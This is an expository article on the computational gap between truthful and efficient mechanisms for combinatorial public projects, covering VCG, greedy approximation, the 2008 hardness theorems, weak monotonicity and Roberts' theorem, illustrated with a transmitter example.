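# The computational gap between truthful and efficient mechanisms

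## Public projects, private values and truthful reporting

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory about how to design rules for collective decisions. A mechanism collects people's reports of what they want, picks one outcome and sets payments. People know their own preferences but the designer does not, so a badly designed mechanism gives them a reason to misreport. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* introduces the field with examples such as elections, auctions and a government's decision to build a bridge. Computer scientists also require the mechanism to run fast.

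*On the hardness of being truthful* (Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer, 2008) introduced the combinatorial public project problem. For this problem, some mechanisms make honesty everyone's best strategy and some algorithms find a good outcome quickly, but no mechanism does both well. The paper proved this separately for communication and for computation.

### Choosing k resources for everyone

In the public project problem, a planner must choose exactly k of m resources, and all n agents share the chosen set. In a combinatorial auction, by contrast, the auctioneer divides the items among the bidders, and each bidder cares only about the bundle they receive.

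Papadimitriou and colleagues gave electing committees on a kibbutz (an Israeli communal settlement) and designing networks as applications. Schapira and Singer (2008), in *Inapproximability of combinatorial public projects*, had Internet-related networks in mind. In the election, the resources are the candidates, k is the number of seats, and every member of the kibbutz gets the same committee. In a network, the resources might be possible links, and the budget pays for k of them.

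Dughmi (2011), in *A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization*, studies a flexible variant in which the planner may choose fewer than k resources instead of exactly k. Extra resources never hurt anyone in this model, so the best achievable total is the same under both rules, and the difference doesn't matter when the only goal is a good algorithm. But the flexible rule gives a mechanism additional outcomes to offer, and Dughmi warns that this has major implications when the mechanism must also give people an incentive to report truthfully.

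Each agent i has a valuation vᵢ, a private function that gives a non-negative value to every set of resources. The empty set is worth 0, and adding resources never lowers the value.

This section uses one small example throughout. The three resources, a, b and c, are radio transmitters, and k = 2. Transmitter a covers districts 1, 2, 3 and 4; b covers 1, 2 and 5; and c covers 3, 4 and 6. Agent 1 values a set by the number of districts it covers. Alone, a is worth 4, and b and c are worth 3 each. The pairs {a, b} and {a, c} each cover five districts, while {b, c} covers all six, so the best pair excludes a, the best single transmitter.

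Agent 1 has what the literature calls a coverage valuation: each resource covers some elements, and a set is worth the number of elements that its members cover between them. Coverage valuations belong to a larger class, the submodular valuations, in which a resource adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, whenever S is contained in T and the resource j lies outside T,

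v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T).

Transmitter c adds 3 districts to the empty set but only 1 to {a}, because a already covers districts 3 and 4. The same reasoning works for any coverage valuation, because j newly covers everything when added to S that it would newly cover when added to T.

Submodularity expresses diminishing returns, and it rules out resources that are valuable only in combination. Roughgarden (2008), in *Lectures on Combinatorial Auctions*, gives the example of an airline that needs a take-off slot at one airport and a matching landing slot at another; either slot alone is nearly useless. Schapira and Singer acknowledge that submodularity is a strong assumption that does not always hold in practice. It is useful here because a conflict between truthfulness and computational efficiency is only interesting if the algorithmic problem is manageable on its own. The problem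 is manageable under submodularity, and they show that even slight relaxations make it much harder.

The planner wants to maximise social welfare, the sum of all agents' values for the chosen set before any payments. When the maximum is out of reach, the usual fallback is a guarantee. A c-approximation always achieves at least 1/c of the best possible social welfare, so c is at least 1 and smaller is better. With agent 1 alone, {a, b} yields 5 where 6 was possible, which is within a factor of 6/5. A mechanism earns the title of 6/5-approximation only if it does at least that well on every possible input. (Some papers quote the fraction achieved, 5/6, instead of the factor lost.)

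### Payments that make honesty optimal

In the simplest form of mechanism, every agent reports a whole valuation, a fixed rule uses the reports to choose a set S, and each agent i pays pᵢ. Agent i's utility is vᵢ(S) − pᵢ, the agent's value for S minus the payment. This assumes that people can measure their value for an outcome in money, which is a fairly mild assumption in many settings.

Mechanisms use payments to avoid a limit that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem places on voting without them. The theorem, which Nisan presents, applies when voters may rank the alternatives in any order and at least three of them can win. The only rule that nobody can manipulate is then a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins.

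A mechanism is truthful if reporting one's true valuation is always a best strategy, whatever the others report. Write A for the rule that picks the outcome, vᵢ for agent i's true valuation, vᵢ′ for any false one and v₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone else. The requirement is that

vᵢ(A(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(A(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)

for every agent, every true valuation, every lie and every combination of other reports. Roughgarden gives two reasons for wanting this. Agents need not spend effort finding out what the others will report. And the planner gets the real numbers to optimise over; an approximation guarantee computed from false reports guarantees nothing about actual welfare.

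The classic truthful mechanism is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. It chooses the outcome with the highest reported welfare and charges each agent for the loss they cause the others. This loss is the highest welfare the others could have had if the agent were absent, minus their welfare under the chosen outcome. In a single-item auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

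Suppose a second agent joins the example and values only transmitter a, so any pair containing a is worth 2 to agent 2 and {b, c} is worth nothing. The last two columns of the table show what VCG would charge for each pair when both agents report honestly.

| Chosen set | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Social welfare | Price for agent 1 | Price for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
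| {a, c} | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| {b, c} | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Two pairs tie at 7; suppose that a fixed tie-breaking rule selects {a, b}. Without agent 2, the choice would have been {b, c}, which agent 1 values at 6. Agent 1 values {a, b} at 5, so agent 2 pays 6 − 5 = 1. Agent 2 gets a value of 2 from {a, b}, the most it could have had without agent 1, so agent 1 pays nothing. The utilities are 5 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2.

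Agent 1 would still prefer {b, c} and could get it by exaggerating. If agent 1 triples every number, the reported welfare of {b, c} becomes 18, against 17 for {a, b}, so VCG chooses {b, c}. Without payments, this lie would raise agent 1's utility from 5 to 6. Under VCG, agent 1 must pay 2, the amount agent 2 loses, and ends up with 4 instead of 5. Agent 2 cannot gain by lying either. Claiming that a is worth 10 changes neither the outcome nor the price, and claiming that it is worth one half changes the outcome to {b, c}, which leaves agent 2 with 0 instead of 1.

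The general proof takes only a few lines. Let hᵢ be the highest welfare that the other agents could have had without agent i. If VCG chooses S, then agent i pays hᵢ minus the others' total reported value for S, and so has a utility of

vᵢ(S) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(S) − hᵢ.

Agent i's report doesn't affect hᵢ, which depends only on the other agents' reports, so i can influence only the first two terms. Their sum is the total welfare of S, calculated from i's true value and the others' reported values. VCG picks the S that maximises total *reported* welfare. If agent i reports honestly, the two totals are the same, so VCG picks the set that is best for i, and no lie can improve on it. This holds even if the other agents lie, because their reports enter both totals in the same way.

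In any truthful mechanism, each agent faces a price for every outcome, and the agent's own report does not affect these prices, as *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010) recalls. In the table, agent 1's report sets agent 2's prices at 1 for either pair with a and 0 for {b, c}, and the mechanism buys the pair that is best for agent 2 at those prices.

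Under VCG, honesty is a best strategy but need not be the only one, and the proof covers only an agent who lies alone. For example, if agent 1 leaves district 6 out of the report, {b, c} seems to be worth only 5. VCG still picks {a, b} and agent 1 still pays nothing, but agent 2's payment drops from 1 to 0. Agent 1 loses nothing by lying, so the two could agree on the lie beforehand and share the saving. Roughgarden's account, like most of the theory, assumes that agents do not collude.

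Under the revelation principle, which Nisan's chapter includes, any mechanism that reaches its outcomes through best strategies of this kind has a counterpart that just asks for valuations and produces the same outcomes and payments. The counterpart may need far more communication, so researchers who count messages study mechanisms with several rounds of questions directly. In those mechanisms, an agent can behave in ways that no valuation would call for, for instance by giving hostile answers in round two to punish what someone else revealed in round one. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, therefore separates two standards. The auction literature usually calls a mechanism truthful if honesty is best as long as the others follow the strategy prescribed for some valuation. The stricter standard, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, requires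 honesty to be best however the others behave. The two coincide when each agent submits a single report, because every possible report is the honest one for some valuation.

### What counts as fast

VCG has to find the best set exactly, once with all the agents and then once for each agent with that agent left out. Whether this is feasible depends on what we measure the effort against, and the obvious choice is misleading.

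Writing down a valuation over m resources can take 2^m − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty set of resources. This is 7 numbers in the example with three transmitters, more than a billion for 30 resources, and about 10^30 for 100. Buchfuhrer (2011) points out in *Limits on Computationally Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Public Projects* that a mechanism given all these numbers as input could check every possible choice of k resources in time proportional to the input's length. The problem then counts as easy, but only because the input is so long. Researchers therefore ask for effort that grows moderately in n and m rather than in the length of the input.

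No notation can make the list short for every valuation. Buchfuhrer proves this by counting, for a class of valuations somewhat wider than the submodular ones, and a similar count works for submodular valuations. Suppose a set of fewer than k resources is worth its size, a set of more than k is worth k, and each set of exactly k is worth either k or k − ½, chosen independently. Every combination of choices gives a submodular valuation. If N is the number of sets of size k, there are 2^N such valuations but only 2^N − 1 strings of fewer than N bits, so at least one valuation needs N bits or more in any notation. For m = 100 and k = 50, N is about 10^29.

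One response is to study only succinct valuations, which can be written out in full in space polynomial in m. Coverage valuations qualify if the number of elements is not too large, since a list of what each resource covers describes them completely. The input is then short, so running time becomes a fair measure. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists use this as a rough dividing line between feasible and infeasible computation.

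NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. The public project problem is NP-hard even with one agent who has a coverage valuation. Deciding whether some k sets in a given collection cover every element is a classic NP-hard problem, and anyone who can find the best k resources can solve it by checking whether that choice covers everything. VCG therefore cannot run in polynomial time for public projects unless P = NP.

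The proofs about computation will also use the class P/poly. It contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time given a short piece of advice, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. Equivalently, circuits of polynomial size solve them, with a separate circuit for each input length. The advice only has to exist, which matters here because an argument may show that a mechanism for m resources must contain some useful structure without giving a quick way to find it. The standard belief is that NP-hard problems lie outside P/poly as well as outside P. If they did not, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes built on NP that most theorists expect to have infinitely many distinct levels, would collapse to one of its lowest levels.

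Another response leaves the valuations unrestricted and treats each agent as a black box that answers queries. In a value query, the agent reports what one set is worth: agent 1 answers 5 for {a, c}. In a demand query, the agent is given a price for each resource and reports which set it would buy. At prices of 2 for a and 1 each for b and c, agent 1 would buy {b, c}, which leaves a surplus of 4. At prices of 1 for a and 2 each for b and c, it would buy only a. A mechanism's complexity is measured by the number of queries it makes. *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* (Blumrosen and Nisan, 2005) shows that demand queries are more powerful, because a polynomial number of them can always replace a value query, while replacing a single demand query may take exponentially many value queries.

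Finding the best set can take many value queries even when the valuation is simple. In the family from the counting argument, suppose one set T of size k is worth k and all others of that size are worth k − ½. An agent could describe this valuation by naming T, which takes m bits. A planner restricted to value queries needs N − 1 of them in the worst case to find T, because each query about a wrong set of size k eliminates only that set. Buchfuhrer proves a lower bound of this kind with a related construction. Missing T loses very little value, so the example shows only that exact optimisation can take many value queries, and proving that approximation is hard takes more work.

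The most generous model counts only the bits that agents send. In Roughgarden's description, the agents follow an agreed protocol, and at each step one of them broadcasts a bit that depends on that agent's own valuation and on what everyone has sent so far. Computation is unlimited, so a lower bound in this model holds whether or not P equals NP, and it applies to every kind of query with short questions and answers. But the model can't show that truthful mechanisms are hard for succinct valuations, because agents can send these in full with a polynomial number of bits. A planner with unlimited computing power can then find the best set, and VCG payments remove any incentive to lie. For coverage valuations with short descriptions, any obstacle to a truthful mechanism must therefore come from running time or from a restriction on the questions it may ask.

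## What truthfulness and speed cost alone and together

When a truthful, fast mechanism does badly, one of the two requirements might cause all of the loss by itself. To show that truthfulness and speed conflict, Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore compared such mechanisms with both truthful mechanisms that have unlimited time and fast algorithms that can take honest reports for granted. There is a gap if a mechanism that must be both truthful and fast guarantees much less welfare than either of these.

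### What each requirement costs alone

For public projects, requiring truthfulness alone does not worsen the approximation. With unlimited time, VCG is truthful and always finds the best set, so it is a 1-approximation. But it may take a very long time, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 resources out of 100.

When the valuations are submodular, a fast algorithm that need not be truthful can come within a constant factor of the optimum. Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard. The announcement of a talk on the result at the Taub Faculty of Computer Science (2008) described the problem as "easily solvable from a computational viewpoint", which is true only if coming within a constant factor counts as solving it.

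A greedy algorithm achieves the constant. It starts with the empty set and adds, k times, the resource that raises social welfare the most. In the example with three transmitters, if agent 1 is the only agent, the algorithm picks transmitter a first because it covers four districts. It then adds b or c, which covers one more district, for a total of five. Choosing {b, c} would have covered six.

The guarantee follows from submodularity. Let W(S) be the social welfare of S, which is submodular because it is a sum of submodular valuations. Let O be a best set of size k, and let S be the set that greedy has built so far. Adding all of O to S would raise the welfare to at least W(O). Each member of O adds at least as much when it joins S alone as when it joins after other members. The k separate gains therefore add up to at least the shortfall W(O) − W(S), so at least one of them is 1/k of the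 shortfall or more. Greedy picks a resource that is at least as good. Every step thus removes at least 1/k of the remaining shortfall, and after k steps

W(O) − W(S) ≤ (1 − 1/k)^k · W(O) < W(O)/e.

The greedy algorithm always achieves more than 1 − 1/e of the best welfare, or about 63%, an approximation ratio of e/(e−1), or about 1.58. For k = 10 the guarantee is slightly better, at 65%. Dughmi credits this guarantee to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. The algorithm asks each agent at most mk value queries.

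No polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the constant e/(e−1) unless P = NP. Buchfuhrer proves this by reducing from maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets from a collection to cover as many elements as possible. The reduction turns each set into a resource and each element into an agent, who values a selection at 1 if it includes a set containing that element and at 0 otherwise. The social welfare of a selection is the number of elements it covers, so any approximation algorithm for public projects achieves the same ratio for maximum coverage. An earlier theorem rules out a ratio of e/(e−1) − ε for maximum coverage, for every constant ε > 0, unless P = NP.

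Even with unlimited computing power, some welfare would be lost if communication had to stay polynomial. *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2012) shows that any ratio below 4/3 by a constant requires exponential communication, even if all agents are truthful. With only two agents, the threshold is 8/7. Greedy needs little communication, so the best ratio in this model is a constant between 4/3 and 1.58.

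### What they cost together

Both 2008 theorems concern deterministic mechanisms that must choose exactly k of m resources. They hold even with only two agents, both with submodular valuations. In both theorems, ε is any positive constant.

By the communication theorem, a truthful mechanism that guarantees an m^(1/2−ε)-approximation needs exponentially many bits of communication in the worst case, however much computing power the agents and the planner have.

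The computational theorem applies to succinct valuations: if a truthful mechanism guarantees an m^(1/2−ε)-approximation in polynomial time, then NP is contained in P/poly.

Later papers differ on the exact conclusion of the computational theorem. Buchfuhrer gives it as stated here, but Dughmi and Vondrák (2011), in *Limitations of Randomized Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions*, replace P/poly with BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. BPP is contained in P/poly, because for each input length some fixed string of random bits works for every input and can serve as the advice. The BPP version is therefore stronger, since it derives a less likely consequence from the same mechanism. Most theorists think both consequences are false.

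The communication theorem would be false for a single agent. The planner could ask the agent to name its favourite set, choose that set and charge nothing, which takes at most m bits and leaves no reason to lie. The computational theorem does have a single-agent version, which Buchfuhrer proves for coverage valuations multiplied by a positive number. He finds this surprising, because a lone agent wants exactly what the planner wants. The difficulty arises because the planner can only approximate the best set, and an agent who knows how the planner's algorithm errs may be able to get a better set by misreporting.

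*The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (2012) notes that the m^(1/2−ε) barrier already holds for coverage valuations. The requirement of exactly k resources matters more than the class of valuations, because the 2008 proof does not carry over to the flexible rule of at most k resources. *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* later obtained the same barrier for the flexible rule, by a different method and for planners who use value queries.

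### A truthful mechanism that comes close to the limit

No payments can make the greedy algorithm truthful, so a planner who requires truthfulness needs another method. Buchfuhrer credits Schapira and Singer with a truthful mechanism that uses only value queries and achieves a ratio of √m. A very short list of possible outcomes is enough to achieve that ratio.

The planner divides the resources into blocks of size k, filling the last block with resources from other blocks if k does not divide m. The planner then asks every agent for the value of every block, chooses the block with the highest total, and charges VCG payments calculated from the same list of blocks. A mechanism's range is the set of outcomes it can select, and a mechanism that always picks the best outcome within a fixed range is maximal-in-range. Such a mechanism is truthful for the same reason as VCG, because the proof needs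 only that the planner maximises reported welfare over a list of outcomes that the reports cannot change.

Two simple lower bounds on the value of the best block use the fact that, under submodularity, the whole is worth no more than the sum of its parts.

- The best set O has k members, so one of them alone is worth at least W(O)/k. Some block contains that resource, and the block is worth at least as much as the resource.
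- The blocks together contain all m resources, so their values add up to at least W(O). There are m/k blocks, rounded up, so the best of them is worth at least W(O) divided by that number.

Ignoring rounding, the mechanism is therefore a min(k, m/k)-approximation. The product of k and m/k is m, so the smaller is at most √m, and the guarantee is weakest when k is close to √m. With 100 resources, the approximation factor is 2 when k is 2 or 50, and 10 when k is 10. If k is a small constant, truthfulness and speed don't conflict, because there are at most m^k sets and VCG can check them all in polynomial time.

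For m = 100 and k = 10, the planner compares only ten sets. The guarantee of one tenth of the best welfare cannot be improved for this list. If a single agent cares about ten particular resources, one in each block, and values a set by how many of them it contains, then every block is worth 1, while all ten resources together, which greedy would find, are worth 10.

A larger range gives a better guarantee. The planner can cut the resources into bundles smaller than k and allow any combination of bundles that adds up to k resources. With 100 resources, k = 10 and bundles of five, for example, the range consists of all pairs from 20 bundles. The best set O has ten resources, so it overlaps at most ten bundles. These bundles, plus others if there are fewer than ten, form five pairs that together contain O, so at least one pair is worth at least W(O)/5.

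| Size of a bundle | Choice the planner makes | Sets in the range | Guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 10 bundles | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 of 20 bundles | 190 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 of 50 bundles | 2,118,760 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 of 100 bundles | about 17 trillion | 1 |

The last row of the table is VCG. The table shows why the bound in the theorems is m^(1/2−ε) rather than √m. When k = √m, combining c bundles gives a ratio of √m/c. For any fixed c, the number of combinations is polynomial in m, so a planner can beat √m by any constant factor. But beating it by a factor of m^ε requires c to grow like m^ε, and the number of combinations is then at least (√m)^c, which outgrows every polynomial. The 2008 theorems are much stronger than this calculation, which covers only one way of building a range. They exclude every deterministic truthful mechanism, including any that might search a huge range without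 listing it.

The theorems are also asymptotic, so they do not establish which ratios are computationally infeasible with 100 resources. The second row of the table shows that a ratio of 5 takes little computation at that size. But the gap grows without limit as m increases. At m = 10,000 and k = 100, greedy still guarantees 63% of the best welfare, while the block mechanism guarantees 1%.

### Problems where one requirement does all the damage

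Two older problems show that a poor guarantee for truthful, fast mechanisms can have other causes. The table gives the ratios for deterministic mechanisms and leaves out factors of m^ε.

| Problem | Truthful, unlimited time | Fast, honesty assumed | Truthful and fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public project, submodular valuations | 1 | 1.58 | √m |
| Scheduling on n unrelated machines | n | at most 2 | n |
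| Auction with single-minded bidders | 1 | √m | √m |

In the scheduling problem, a planner assigns tasks to n machines and wants to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes. The machines are "unrelated", meaning that one may be quick at some tasks and slow at others. Each belongs to an owner who alone knows its speeds and wants payment for its working time. If the owners are honest, an algorithm with unlimited time finds the best schedule, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds one with at most twice the minimum makespan, as Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2020) recall in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*.

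VCG is fast to compute here, since it gives each task to the machine that does it most quickly. But this minimises the total working time, not the makespan. Suppose there are three tasks and three machines, and machine 1 needs 60 minutes for each task while the other two need 61. VCG gives all three tasks to machine 1, which finishes after 180 minutes. With one task each, the machines would finish after 61. With n machines, the ratio of VCG's makespan to the best makespan can approach n but can't exceed it. This is because VCG's makespan is at most its total working time, which is no more than the total in the best schedule, and that is at most n times the best makespan.

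Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism does better, however long it runs. For about two decades the best lower bounds were small constants. The 2020 paper raised the bound to √(n−1), and *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) then proved the full conjecture. For every deterministic truthful mechanism, there are instances in which one machine receives tasks that take it almost n times as long as the whole group would need if the machines shared them. The proof makes no assumption about computing time, so truthfulness alone causes the loss and more computing power would not reduce it. In public projects, by contrast, unlimited computing power removes the loss, because the planner's objective is the sum that VCG maximises.

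In auctions with single-minded bidders, by contrast, the need for speed causes the loss. Each bidder wants one particular bundle of items and places no value on any set that doesn't contain it. Choosing the best group of winners is the set packing problem. Dughmi and Vondrák recall that approximating it within m^(1/2−ε), where m is the number of items, is NP-hard. Even an auctioneer who knew every bidder's true value would therefore face an approximation ratio of about √m.

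Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, designed a fast truthful auction that matches this ratio. It ranks bids from highest to lowest by vᵢ/√|Sᵢ|, where vᵢ is the amount bid and |Sᵢ| is the number of items in the bundle, then accepts each bid in turn if all its items are still available. A winner pays the lowest amount that would still have won. For example, if four items are for sale and one bidder offers 3 for a single item while another offers 8 for all four, their scores are 3 and 4, so the second bidder wins. Any bid above 6 would have kept the second bidder's score above 3, so the price is 6. Bidding more than 8 would not change the price, and bidding less could only lose a bundle worth more to the bidder than its price. Asking for extra items lowers the score and raises the price.

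The proof of the ratio, which the lecture slides *Combinatorial Auction* (2023) set out, assigns each winner j in the best allocation to a greedy winner i. If j also wins in the greedy auction, i is j itself. Otherwise i is a bidder who came earlier in the ranking and took an item that j wanted. Either way, i's score is at least as high as j's, so vⱼ ≤ vᵢ√|Sⱼ|/√|Sᵢ|. Suppose that r bidders are assigned to i. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

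Σⱼ √|Sⱼ| ≤ √r · √(Σⱼ |Sⱼ|) ≤ √|Sᵢ| · √m.

The last step holds because the r bundles do not overlap, so they contain at most m items in total. Each also includes a different item of Sᵢ, so r is at most |Sᵢ|. The r bidders' values therefore sum to at most √m · vᵢ, and adding this bound over all greedy winners gives the ratio.

The greedy algorithm can be truthful in this auction because a single-minded bidder either gets the bundle or doesn't, so one threshold price is enough to make truthful bidding optimal. A single threshold doesn't work for a public project, where an agent may assign a different value to every set of k resources.

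## Why truthful mechanisms optimise exactly over a fixed set of outcomes

In a public project, each agent faces a price for every set that the planner might choose. The 2008 impossibility proofs start from these prices. *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* describes the strategy as "characterize and optimize", which means first working out what every truthful mechanism must look like, ignoring running time, and then showing that no mechanism of that form can be both fast and good. The characterisation turns a statement about incentives into one about ordinary optimisation.

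### Price lists and weak monotonicity

In a truthful mechanism, agent i's payment can depend only on the set S it receives and on the others' reports. If two reports by agent i led to the same S but different payments while the others' reports stayed fixed, an agent whose true valuation was the report with the higher payment would submit the other one instead. For fixed reports by the others, each set S therefore has a price p(S). The sets that agent i can obtain by some report form its menu, and all other sets have an infinite price.

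The chosen set must maximise vᵢ(S) − p(S) over the menu. If another set on the menu gave agent i more utility, the agent would submit whatever report leads to it. Conversely, a mechanism is truthful if it always gives each agent a favourite set from a price list that the agent's own report cannot change. This condition is demanding in a public project because everyone gets the same set, so the planner needs n price lists for which a single set is every agent's favourite.

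Price lists restrict how the choice can respond to a change of report. Suppose that agent i's report v leads to S, that the report v′ leads to T, and that nobody else changes anything. An agent with valuation v must not prefer T, and an agent with valuation v′ must not prefer S:

v(S) − p(S) ≥ v(T) − p(T) and v′(T) − p(T) ≥ v′(S) − p(S).

Rearranging both gives a lower and an upper limit on the price difference:

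v(T) − v(S) ≤ p(T) − p(S) ≤ v′(T) − v′(S).

Leaving out the middle term gives a condition without payments, v′(T) − v′(S) ≥ v(T) − v(S), usually called weak monotonicity (Epitropou, 2013, *Truthful Mechanisms*). If a new report moves the choice from S to T, the value of T relative to S must not have fallen. No payments can turn an algorithm that violates this condition into a truthful mechanism.

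### No payments make greedy truthful

The greedy algorithm violates weak monotonicity even with one agent and three resources. In the running example, transmitter a covers districts 1 to 4, b covers 1, 2 and 5, c covers 3, 4 and 6, and the planner chooses two transmitters. If each district contains ten villages and agent 1 counts villages instead of districts, all the values are multiplied by 10. Greedy still takes a first, which leaves b and c tied. We assume the tie is broken in favour of b, since otherwise the same argument works with b and c exchanged. Greedy then chooses {a, b}, worth 50, although {b, c} is worth 60.

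If a instead covers nothing for an agent, while b and c cover the same districts as before and each district counts once, the greedy algorithm chooses {b, c}, worth 6, over {a, b}, worth 3.

| Agent's true valuation | Greedy chooses | Value of {a, b} | Value of {b, c} | Extra price of {b, c} over {a, b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten villages in each district | {a, b} | 50 | 60 | at least 10 |
| One village in each district, a covers nothing | {b, c} | 3 | 6 | at most 3 |

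There are no other agents, so the price list is the same in both rows, and no list makes truthful reporting best in both. If {b, c} costs 5 more than {a, b}, an agent with the first row's valuation can claim that a covers nothing and gain 10 in value by paying 5 more. If {b, c} costs 12 more, an agent with the second row's valuation does better to submit the first row's, giving up 3 in value to save 12.

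Without the factor of 10, the first row would require an extra price of at least 1, which is compatible with the upper limit of 3. The scaling matters because greedy makes the same choice when an agent multiplies every value by the same number, while the price difference stays fixed. The same problem arises for any single-agent algorithm that ignores scale. If it chooses S when the menu also contains a more valuable set T, a large enough multiple of the valuation makes the extra value of T exceed any finite price difference. To be truthful, such an algorithm must therefore choose a set of maximum value from its menu.

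Greedy's loss of a sixth of the value is acceptable as an approximation, but it gives an agent who can foresee it a reason to lie. A truthful planner can still accept a loss by excluding good sets from the fixed range of outcomes it considers, as the block mechanism does.

### Affine maximisers

With one agent, the price list never changes, so a truthful mechanism always maximises v(S) − p(S) over a fixed range. With several agents, each agent's prices may depend on what the others report, and nothing so far prevents them from depending on it in a complicated way. Affine maximisers have a simple form of dependence. The planner fixes a range R, a positive weight wᵢ for each agent and a bonus c(S), positive or negative, for each set in the range. The planner then chooses the S in R that maximises

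c(S) + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(S).

If all weights are 1 and all bonuses are 0, the mechanism is maximal-in-range. If its range also includes every set of size k, it is VCG.

In the earlier example with two agents, {a, b} is worth 5 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, while {b, c} is worth 6 and 0, so VCG chose {a, b}. If the planner gives agent 1 a weight of 3, the totals become 17 for {a, b} and 18 for {b, c}, and {b, c} wins. A negative bonus can represent a cost that the agents do not bear. If building transmitter c costs the planner 4 on the same scale, every set with c has a bonus of −4. The total for {b, c} then falls to 14, and {a, b} wins again.

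The payments that make an affine maximiser truthful generalise those of VCG. Let hᵢ be any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. When the planner chooses S, agent i pays

pᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wⱼ/wᵢ)vⱼ(S) − c(S)/wᵢ.

Agent i's utility, vᵢ(S) − pᵢ, is then

(1/wᵢ) · [c(S) + Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ(S)] − hᵢ,

with i's true valuation and the others' reported ones in the sum. The bracket has the same form as the quantity that the planner maximises, so honesty is optimal for the same reason as under VCG.

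In the weighted example, agent 1 pays 2/3 more for {b, c} than for {a, b}, because the weights scale agent 2's loss of 2 down to 2/3. Agent 1 values {b, c} at 1 more than {a, b}, so {b, c} is the better purchase. Under VCG, {b, c} cost 2 more, which exceeded its extra value to agent 1.

Bonuses matter little when values are large. If every agent multiplies every value by t, the planner's choice maximises Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(S) + c(S)/t, and the bonus term c(S)/t shrinks towards zero as t grows. Because the range is finite, for any given valuations the planner must choose a set with the highest weighted welfare in the range once t is large enough. An approximation guarantee has to hold at every scale, so the planner cannot use bonuses to avoid exact optimisation over the range.

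### Roberts' theorem

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that every truthful deterministic mechanism is an affine maximiser if it can select at least three outcomes and each agent's valuation can be any assignment of real numbers to the outcomes. Some of the affine maximiser's weights may be zero.

When an agent has zero weight, tie-breaking can make a rule untruthful. Suppose agent 2 has weight zero and the planner breaks agent 1's ties by choosing whatever agent 2 reports liking least. The rule fits the formula, but agent 2 has a reason to lie. *Implementation and Aggregation in Restricted Domains* corrects the equivalence for finitely many outcomes by showing that the truthful rules are exactly the lexicographic affine maximisers, which break ties with a second affine maximiser, any remaining ties with a third, and so on. When every weight is positive, any way of breaking ties keeps the rule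 truthful, because the payments make each agent indifferent between the tied outcomes.

The proof of Roberts' theorem compares outcomes in pairs. For any reports under which outcome x wins, subtracting each agent's value for y from its value for x gives n numbers, which form a point in n-dimensional space. The set of all such points is the region in which x can win against y. If every agent's value for x rises relative to every other outcome, applying weak monotonicity to one agent at a time shows that x still wins. Increasing all the coordinates of a point therefore never takes it out of the region.

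Apart from boundary cases, if a point α is enough for x to win against y, and β is enough for y to win against a third outcome z, then α + β is enough for x to win against z. This additive property makes all the regions the same after shifts that correspond to the bonuses. It also makes them convex, meaning that each region contains the line segment between any two of its points. The regions for x against y and for y against x together fill the space. Because both are convex, the boundary between them must be flat, and its slope gives the weights.

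With only two possible outcomes there is no third outcome z, and other truthful rules exist, such as majority voting among three agents. Voting for the outcome they prefer is always a best strategy for each agent, even without payments. But two agents can outvote the third however much the third would lose, so no set of positive weights on the agents' values describes the rule. None of the weights can be zero either, because each agent's vote can change the outcome.

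### The characterisation for public projects

Public projects appear to violate Roberts' second premise because agents cannot have arbitrary valuations. Their values never fall when the planner adds resources, and returns diminish. Papadimitriou and colleagues nevertheless proved a similar characterisation, and both of their impossibility theorems depend on it. Dughmi and Vondrák state it for two agents, where every truthful mechanism is an affine maximiser. The characterisation holds whatever approximation ratio the mechanism achieves, so the later steps of the impossibility proofs can start from any truthful mechanism.

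The result applies to any deterministic mechanism that chooses exactly k of m resources, is truthful for all submodular valuations and has at least three sets in its range. For each such mechanism, there are weights wᵢ and bonuses c(S) such that the chosen set always maximises c(S) + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(S) over the range. The condition on the range is necessary because agents could vote between two fixed sets. It excludes little of interest when k is less than m/2, because two sets of size k then leave some resource out of both, and a mechanism with only those sets achieves nothing if that resource is the only valuable one.

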